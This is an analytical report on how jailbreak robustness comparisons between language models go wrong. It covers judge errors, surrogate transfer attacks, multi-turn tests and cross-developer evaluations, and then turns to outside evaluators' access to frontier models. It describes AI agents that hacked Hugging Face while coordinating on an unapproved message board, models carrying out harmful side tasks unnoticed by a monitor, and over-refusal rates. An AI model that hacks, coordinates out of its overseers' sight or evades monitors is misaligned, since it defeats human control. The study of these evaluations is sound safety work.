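Suppose attacks really succeed 5% of the time on model A and 10% on model B, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies from both. Model A declines in a roundabout way that the judge often mistakes for compliance, so its false-positive rate is 10%. Model B refuses bluntly, and its false-positive rate is 1%. The expected ASRs are

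A: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 14%

B: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 9.9%

Model A looks weaker although it is twice as robust. More prompts would only make the tester more confident in the wrong order.

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look more robust than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is right about 80% of replies from each. The expected attack success rates based on the judge's labels are 60% and 46%, because its mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly misses on the second.

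They also cite an actual case, from other researchers' study of adaptive jailbreaks, in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave the attack an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT as judge gave 64% and 36%. The judges may have applied different standards as well as made different mistakes, but a reader can't tell from either pair of figures which model is more robust. The same study reports that its judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, which rarely happened with other models.

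Errors in the set of goals can be just as misleading. The 160 requests in the study of 17 jailbreaks were supposed to violate providers' policies. Without any jailbreak, they had ASRs of 31% to 52%, depending on the model. But some were harmless, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

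A test that includes harmless requests penalises helpful models. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are harmless. One model answers all 30 and complies with five of the 70 harmful requests, which gives an ASR of 35%. Another refuses the harmless requests and complies with 14 of the harmful ones, so its ASR is 14%. The second model looks safer, even though it complied with nearly three times as many harmful requests.

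### A surrogate related to one of the targets

Suppose a direct search finds a working attack for 80% of goals on each of two closed models, so they are equally weak. A tester who can't run a direct search builds attacks on an open model distilled from the first. These attacks succeed on 60% of goals on the first model and 20% on the second, and the tester wrongly concludes that the second is more robust. If the tester had used an open model distilled from the second, the result could easily have been reversed.

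The experiments of Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues include a real case of this among open models. Direct searches succeeded on every request to both gpt-oss-20B and Llama 3.1 70B. But attacks built on gpt-oss-120B worked better on gpt-oss-20B than on Llama, while attacks built on Qwen3-8B worked better on Llama. Someone with only one of these surrogates would have been confident about which model was more robust, but their answer would have depended on which surrogate they had.

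An attack success rate measured with one surrogate still estimates how each model would fare against attackers who use that surrogate, and many attackers may well use the same popular open models. The rate becomes misleading when the tester presents it as a measure of robustness to attacks in general.

A lower success rate for transfer attacks doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more robust. In 2023, "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" reported that GCG suffixes succeeded less often against GPT-4 than against GPT-3.5, and less often against Claude-2 than against Claude-1. The paper warned that this trend might not reflect progress in safety training, because the suffixes were optimized using Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on GPT-3.5 outputs. This could have raised the success rate against GPT-3.5 even if GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were equally vulnerable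 to direct attacks.

None of the surrogate models used to produce these figures was a known imitation of either Claude model, so imitation doesn't explain the gap between the two. That gap is therefore better evidence of a real difference in robustness, although the researchers did get Claude-2 to comply in individual cases by adjusting the attack by hand. PaLM-2 can't be clearly ranked against the other models because the researchers gave it more chances to comply.

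### Fifteen closed models and two rankings

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI in 2026. It sent each model the same 2,006 single prompts. It also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, where the attacker could respond to refusals by rephrasing the request or splitting it into parts.

| Model | ASR with single prompts | ASR with multi-turn attacks |
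|---|---|---|
| Five Claude models | 2.19% to 3.64% | 11.16% to 16.20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Nova 2 Lite was the most robust model in the study against multi-turn attacks, but more than a third of single-prompt attacks succeeded against it. For eight of the 15 models, attack success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points between the two tests, and which test had the higher rate varied by model.

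Cisco concludes that single-prompt results don't predict how well a model will withstand an attacker who adapts. But its single-prompt and multi-turn tests seem to differ in more than the number of turns. An attacker with several turns can stop after the first, so with the same goals, opening prompts and judging, multi-turn attacks should succeed at least as often as single prompts. For Nova 2 Lite, they succeeded less than a quarter as often. The goals or prompts probably differ, so the ninefold increase that Cisco reports for GPT-5.4 doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone. Comparing models within the same test is safer, because each model faced the same prompts and testing software.

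Some of those comparisons are still weak. On average, each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks in 97 conversations. If the attacks were independent, the 8.5-point gap between GPT-5.4 and the weakest Claude model would be too large to attribute to chance. But if all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together, each model would have only about 97 independent results, and chance could explain the gap. Gemini 3 Pro's ASR would be clearly higher than Claude's in either case.

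The choice of goals may also affect the comparison. With single prompts, models failed most on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. Developers may reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should swear on request, and a model whose developer allows it would lose points without breaking that developer's rules.

The same model can even rank differently depending on whether its reasoning mode is on. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a multi-turn ASR of 88.30% with reasoning off, the highest in the study. With reasoning on, its ASR was 43.47%, well below Gemini 3 Pro's.

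Which of Cisco's two rankings is more useful depends on the attacker. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, argues that real adversaries don't stop at the first refusal and that single-turn tests describe scenarios attackers don't use. That is true of someone typing into a chatbot, but the single-turn ranking may be the better guide to attackers who get only one attempt.

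Cisco also has a commercial interest in one of its conclusions. It argues that companies need protection outside the model because no model withstands persistent attacks, and it says its findings will inform its own product, AI Defense. This gives Cisco a reason to emphasise how vulnerable all the models are, but no obvious reason to favour one developer over another.

### Two developers test each other's models

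In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models through the API. Each relaxed some of its external filters for the other, so the results came closer to comparing models than deployed systems. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report Anthropic's tests of the same six models. Both companies said they were not aiming for precise comparisons.

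OpenAI's main jailbreak test asked each model 60 prohibited questions in about 20 variations. An automatic grader rated how bad each reply was, and the final score covered only the worst tenth of attempts. The two Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the difference to grader errors, which were more common for Claude.

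In one case, a landlord asked how to conceal his discrimination against tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which instead listed lawful criteria that apply equally to all applicants. The judge in the worked example made the same kind of error when it misclassified an indirect refusal.

Scoring only the worst attempts makes grading errors more damaging. The test had about 1,200 attempts per model, so the worst tenth is about 120. If the grader mistakenly gave very bad ratings to 5% of all attempts, those replies, about 60 of them, could make up half of the tenth that determines the score.

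GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did much worse than the other four models, and OpenAI's researchers were confident that grader errors didn't explain this. Anthropic found a similar pattern in tests where an agent built on Claude held long conversations with each model and a Claude judge scored how far the model cooperated with misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often more permissive than Anthropic's researchers expected, while o3 was comparable to the Claude models or better.

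The ranking of o3 and Claude is less certain. In Anthropic's other test of misuse, a different agent chose its own lines of attack in 50 runs per model, and o3 did no better than the Claude models. The two companies also configured Claude differently, with OpenAI leaving its reasoning mode on in most tests and Anthropic turning it off in these conversations. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude did better with reasoning off, the opposite of Cisco's result for Grok.

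Another of OpenAI's tests shows how the origin of the attacks can bias a comparison. Human testers had developed conversations that got particular OpenAI models to violate their system prompts, and OpenAI replayed these on all the models. Claude did best, slightly ahead of o3. OpenAI points out that this was to be expected, since the attacks targeted its own models and may miss weaknesses in Claude.

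A model can also seem robust because it isn't capable enough to do harm. Claude sometimes resisted requests in languages with little training data, apparently because it didn't understand them. Test software can also lower a model's success rate. When Anthropic measured how well models could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, OpenAI's models succeeded less often than Claude, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to Anthropic's software, which did not preserve their hidden reasoning between turns. A more capable model or better software might raise these low success rates.

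Some tests could not separate the models, so in Kaur's terms they had no discrimination. In one, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores for keeping a password secret.

### The same attacks on every model

Replaying a fixed set of attacks gives every model the same prompts, but which prompts are in the set still depends on how the attacks were collected. Dziemian and colleagues measured robustness in their open competition and by replaying successful attacks from it. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least robust in the competition by a wide margin, but in the replay Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did worse, with attack success rates of 53% and 51% compared with Gemini's 45%.

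The overall rates in the competition also cover different tasks for different models. Three of the models cannot process images, so they were not tested on the tasks that involve operating a computer through screenshots. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested on them and had an ASR of 16.2%, compared with 8.9% when it used ordinary tools. Without the screenshot tasks, Gemini would still have had the highest overall ASR, but by a smaller margin.

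The size of the gap between two models also depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often as attempts against Opus 4.5. But participants succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main competition and against Opus in 13, a ratio of less than three. Opus is more robust by both measures, but a company that fears even one successful attack should pay more attention to the ratio for scenarios.

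In other respects the competition was a fairer test than most. Participants saw the models under random names, so they couldn't concentrate on a famous one. Most of the models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and the order stayed largely stable over time. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, which leaves less to a judge's interpretation. Still, a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real use. (The paper's authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but not Google.)

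A fixed set of attacks can also become less fair over time. The organisers gave each participating developer the successful attacks on its own models and on open models, so later tests with the same set may favour developers that have trained on those attacks.

### What large gaps can still show

None of these comparisons fully meets the requirements of Chouldechova and colleagues, but some of the gaps are too large for plausible errors to explain. Suppose the judge in Cisco's study had a sensitivity of at least 80% and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on every model. Solving the formula for the true rate gives

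α = (ASR − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Gemini 3 Pro's multi-turn attack success rate, measured at 73.35%, could be as low as 70%, while the weakest Claude model's, measured at 16.20%, could be as high as 20%. Errors within these limits cannot reverse the order. But with single prompts, GPT-5.4's rate of 2.74% falls within the Claude models' range, and small differences in the judge's errors could put it anywhere among them.

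The claim that one model is more robust than another is better supported when the result repeats under different conditions. Claude models had much lower ASRs than Gemini models in both of Cisco's tests and in the competition, where no Claude model exceeded 1.3%. They also did much better than Gemini 3 Flash against the conversations that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues built on an OpenAI model. These studies used different attacks, goals and judges, and mostly different versions of the models, so unrelated errors are unlikely to have favoured the same developer every time.

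However, an error common to all the studies would not average out. If one provider's API has stronger filters, every test through it will make that provider's models look more robust. The evidence therefore supports claims about the deployed systems of 2025 and early 2026 better than claims about the models alone, and it doesn't guarantee that the next Gemini will be weaker than the next Claude.

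Other results did not recur across tests. Nova 2 Lite placed first in Cisco's multi-turn test but did poorly on single prompts, and Dziemian and colleagues found Amazon's Nova models generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT families. A buyer who saw only the multi-turn ranking would have chosen a model that ranked much lower in two other tests.

There is better evidence that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are weaker than o3, because two companies found this with different tests. OpenAI's finding also counted against its own products. A Claude judge that favoured Claude's style would have made o3 look worse, so Anthropic's favourable result for o3 is more credible than an equally favourable result for Claude would have been.

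### What a comparison has to report

A defensible comparison must first define what it measures. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend writing down the success criterion, the goals and the attacker's resources before running any attack, and checking that complying with each test request would meet the criterion. The report must also identify the model version, settings and filters, and say where the attacks came from. If they came from a surrogate model, results from a second, unrelated surrogate would show how much the choice of surrogate matters. Attacking each model directly would be better still.

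Publishing the verdict on every reply lets readers calculate ASRs for other numbers of attempts. If c of n replies to a request were harmful, the chance that k of them, picked at random, include at least one harmful reply is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two harmful replies out of 50, this gives 4% for one attempt and 36% for ten. Averaging over all requests gives the ASR for k attempts, so a reader can compare two studies that used different numbers. Authors rarely publish enough detail for this. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs were not sufficient.

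The judge's error rates must be estimated separately for each model, which means checking many replies by hand. Model A had an observed ASR of 14%, and the judge's sensitivity on its replies was 90%. If people check 100 of its harmless replies and find that the judge flagged ten, the 95% range for the false-positive rate is about 4% to 16%. The true success rate could be anything from zero to about 12%, which is too wide a range to rank model A against model B at 10%. With 1,000 checked replies and the same observed false-positive rate, the range for the true success rate narrows to about 3% to 7%.

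An average over many kinds of attack can hide large differences, so Cisco recommends publishing a separate ASR for each kind. In its study, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 points apart within every family of multi-turn attacks. Evaluators should also report how often each model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. In Anthropic's tests, o3 showed marked over-refusal in about 4% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 4 in less than 1%, though most of these conversations were extreme cases.

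A comparison that met these standards might conclude that attackers achieved 30% of 200 goals on one system and 55% on another, after correction for the judge's errors. It would specify that both systems were tested in June, with default settings and up to 50 direct attempts per goal. A customer whose users are unlikely to try 50 times would need the figures for fewer attempts, where the ranking might be reversed.

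## What does deeper access add, and who gets it?

A developer who wants to know why a system didn't answer a question can switch off the filters and ask again. If the system still doesn't answer, the developer can ask a helpful-only version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse requests. Ordinary customers can't run either check. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed three levels of access, all of which would let outside evaluators run both checks.

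| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries before release, with filters on or off; chains of thought; a helpful-only version; checkpoints, which are copies saved during training | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; token probabilities; control over sampling; the filters' verdicts | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective; the filters themselves |
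| Information | System prompt; the system's tools and permissions; sensitive topics in the training data; how the filters work and perform; brief statements about internal tests | Deployment settings; how the developer ran its internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
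| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Releases with a significant jump in capability | Step changes in capability, or cases where the release depends on the result |

AL1 counts as black-box access, but it gives an evaluator much more than a customer's account does. An evaluator can run the same attacks with the filters on and then off to measure separately how often the model complies and how much the filters stop, whereas a customer sees only the combined result.

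AL2 makes rare failures cheaper to measure. A tester with token probabilities can calculate directly how likely the model is to begin its reply with the murderer's name, instead of collecting tens of thousands of replies, though only for wordings they think to check. Fine-tuning helps to find abilities that prompts don't bring out, such as the biological knowledge that Che and colleagues recovered after unlearning. (Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, so two reports may describe the same arrangement differently.)

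At AL3, an evaluator can compute gradients on the closed model itself and no longer needs a surrogate. A failed GCG search then can't be due to a poor surrogate, although the search may still have been too weak. The evaluator can also attack a filter separately from the model, or check the activations for signs that the model recognises a test.

Evaluators need time to use any of this access. According to the proposal, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests but not design new ones, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert resistance to their developers, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, no leading company seemed to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. During a long evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the findings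 may describe a version that is never released.

Companies can partly substitute one kind of access for another. Token probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs, which helps when time is short. A company that wants to keep its documents private can offer deeper access to the model instead. But documents can't fully replace access to the model. Even with the complete training data, an evaluator who can only send queries may have little chance of finding a backdoor.

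### Grading the conclusion instead of the tools

Brundage and colleagues proposed a different scale in the same month. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure how confident one can be in an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues call this level the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at its risks as an organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

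An evaluator with AL3 access to a model could still reach only modest assurance if, for instance, they had no proof that the company uses the same model internally or that its test records are complete. An auditor also can't tell from gradients whether a company follows its own rules for delaying a release, and needs interviews and records of decisions to check.

Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A company could then no longer cite an audit of a model after updating the model in ways that matter.

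### What evaluators have seen so far

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), in a safety survey of AI companies, that outside assessors had tested early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. API customers get access to a model only after its launch, so they can't tell how earlier versions behaved or warn anyone before the release.

OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details such as classifier scores and known vulnerabilities. A customer usually learns only whether a classifier blocked a request. A score shows how close the request came to getting through, so the institutes could find weaknesses with fewer attempts and attribute them to the classifier instead of the model.

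METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic. It received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. This let METR compare Anthropic's public argument with some of the evidence behind it, which it could not have done from Claude's replies alone.

Several companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told it how staff used and monitored AI inside the company. METR could therefore assess risks from models that customers could not query. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

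Such work depends on the developer's consent. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists its assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. The assessments it carried out without company involvement were of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish model weights. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have provided access and tokens.

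The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a different kind of access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to work out why OpenAI's agents had hacked the company over several days. The three investigators, from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices and studied records of the agents, which had coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. An outsider with an API account could have given a similar task to a released model, but could not have learned what these agents wrote to each other or how they reasoned.

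The investigators had little time. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. They therefore had much better evidence than an API test could provide, but their analysis of it was incomplete.

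According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would need, among other things, to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, review complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Such a search could show whether the agents had behaved this way before, which six days with transcripts of one incident could not.

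METR also spent 11 weeks studying how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* summarises the report, which METR published in November 2026. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Three of the models behind this result had finished training between July and October and were still unreleased, so an outsider who tested only public models would have had no data on them.

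### The promise of employee-like access

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team deeper access. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto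 METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction.

Anthropic reserves these terms for the highest of three planned tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in this tier.

OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table lists their tasks alongside the two arrangements at Anthropic. Evaluators could not answer any of the questions in the last column through a public API.

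| Evaluator and host | Access | Question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much like that of a risk assessment employee | Do Anthropic's internal practices and incidents match its public account of the risks? |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A narrow review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Does the company's evidence support the chapter? |
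| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; code, training data, results of training runs, checkpoints | Did training reward models for subverting human control? |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Which misbehaviour did OpenAI's own tests and monitors miss? |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models with raw chains of thought; selected internal tests and many transcripts | How well do OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
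| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | What inside a model accounts for unwanted behaviour? |

In January, *Expanding External Access* found no case of outside evaluators with white-box access to a closed model. Goodfire now seems to have such access to OpenAI's models, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to improve the models. This makes the work less useful as an independent check on OpenAI than its technical depth suggests.

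The other three evaluators also have useful access, but less than an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI decides in advance which employees they may interview. OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that evaluators can ask to speak to others. It also said that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

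How much these limits matter depends on the question. To find out whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo mostly needs the training data, the rewards and the checkpoints, which it will get. Access to Slack and to employees the company had not selected would be much more useful to an evaluator who wanted to know whether OpenAI keeps its own safety rules. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments covers that question.

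According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the information looks bad. Before Apollo can publish something it learned from a conversation with an employee, it must confirm the information independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to give one, Apollo may say so.

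Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work as essential. Transluce will similarly report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. These disclosures let readers judge how incomplete an assessment was, but they don't supply the missing evidence. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public could learn that Transluce tested such a model without learning whether it found a fault. The full report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

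By late November, Anthropic had nearly kept its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had agreed only to brief pilots that fell well short of what Altman had promised. Transluce's six-week pilot was due to start in early December, so its results will come in 2027 at the earliest. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow it with a broader assessment early that year, but they haven't settled the details.

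### Leaks, trade secrets and how to protect them

Developers' most serious objection is that deeper access could leak the model or its design. Even token probabilities reveal something. *Expanding External Access* cites Carlini and colleagues (2024), who used them to work out details of a model's architecture. The mathematics is simple. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list x of h internal numbers by a fixed table W to get one score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

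z = Wx

The same W applies to every prompt, so the lists of scores can vary in at most h independent directions, however many tokens there are. With 100,000 tokens and an h of 4,000, about 1,000 of any 5,000 complete lists will be combinations of the others. Counting the independent lists gives h, which the developer may have wanted to keep secret and which helps to estimate the model's size. The logarithms of the token probabilities can also be used, since they differ from the scores by one constant per list, which adds at most one direction. Either way, the method needs complete lists, which ordinary text replies don't include.

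Knowing h reveals much less than having the weights. But *Expanding External Access* warns that gradients and activations could help an evaluator recover more, including internal parameters and perhaps weights. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. If a list of ways around the filters leaked, it would be useful to criminals.

The usual reply is that evaluators can work with a model without possessing it. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run approved computations through an interface, or invite them to its offices. Other industries already use non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts, logs of everything a visitor opens, and supervised rooms for reading documents. On this basis, *Expanding External Access* concludes that companies could offer AL2 today without significant security risks. The comparison makes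 this plausible, but it doesn't show how well the safeguards would protect a frontier model. Some tools for private access are also still clumsy. For example, secure enclaves, which let someone compute on data without seeing it, require all parties to be online at the same time.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR uses several of these measures, since the evaluators work on company hardware and cannot see the models' architecture. The January proposal also suggests a dedicated liaison to address another objection, that outside evaluations take up staff time.

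Evaluators who work in secure rooms still remember what they learn there, and companies worry that they might take it to a rival. Reuters reports talks about having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. These measures would protect secrets, but an observer may make the evaluators' conversations with staff less frank, and few organisations have enough experts to keep a separate team for each company.

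Contracts can also restrict publication. One contract that Reuters saw bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter to demand independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

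Even evaluators with full editorial control may censor themselves if they need the developer's goodwill. METR and Redwood said that OpenAI's redactions removed almost nothing important from their Hugging Face report. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted it.

Money can create a similar problem. Transluce, like METR, accepts no payment. Anthropic is paying Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this arrangement seems to conflict with the evaluators' open letter, in which they argue that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

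Technical safeguards don't help when the finding itself is what a company wants to keep secret. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that revealing them would show competitors how to go faster and increase the danger METR was warning about. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't verify it without the redacted evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could at least check METR's conclusion without publishing the details.

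### Pledges and legal duties

No legal duty backs the promises made in September. Executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month, committing to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord's steps as voluntary, and the accord does not specify how the reviews should work. OpenAI says that its pilots support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord never mentions access like an employee's, so the pilots can support those commitments even though they fall short of Altman's promise.

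European rules are more specific. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, signatories must also provide the versions of the model with the fewest safety measures, along with their chains of thought. *Expanding External Access* infers from such provisions that AL1 is the minimum for signatories, but acknowledges that the Code is open to interpretation. If this reading is right, the single week that evaluators had with some Claude models in 2025 would usually be too short.

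The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an API or by other technical means, including the source code. The article does not set the depth of access, which could range from ordinary queries to white-box tests depending on the case.

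Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these rules in August 2026. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If OpenAI refuses a request from Transluce, by contrast, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, and tell the public.
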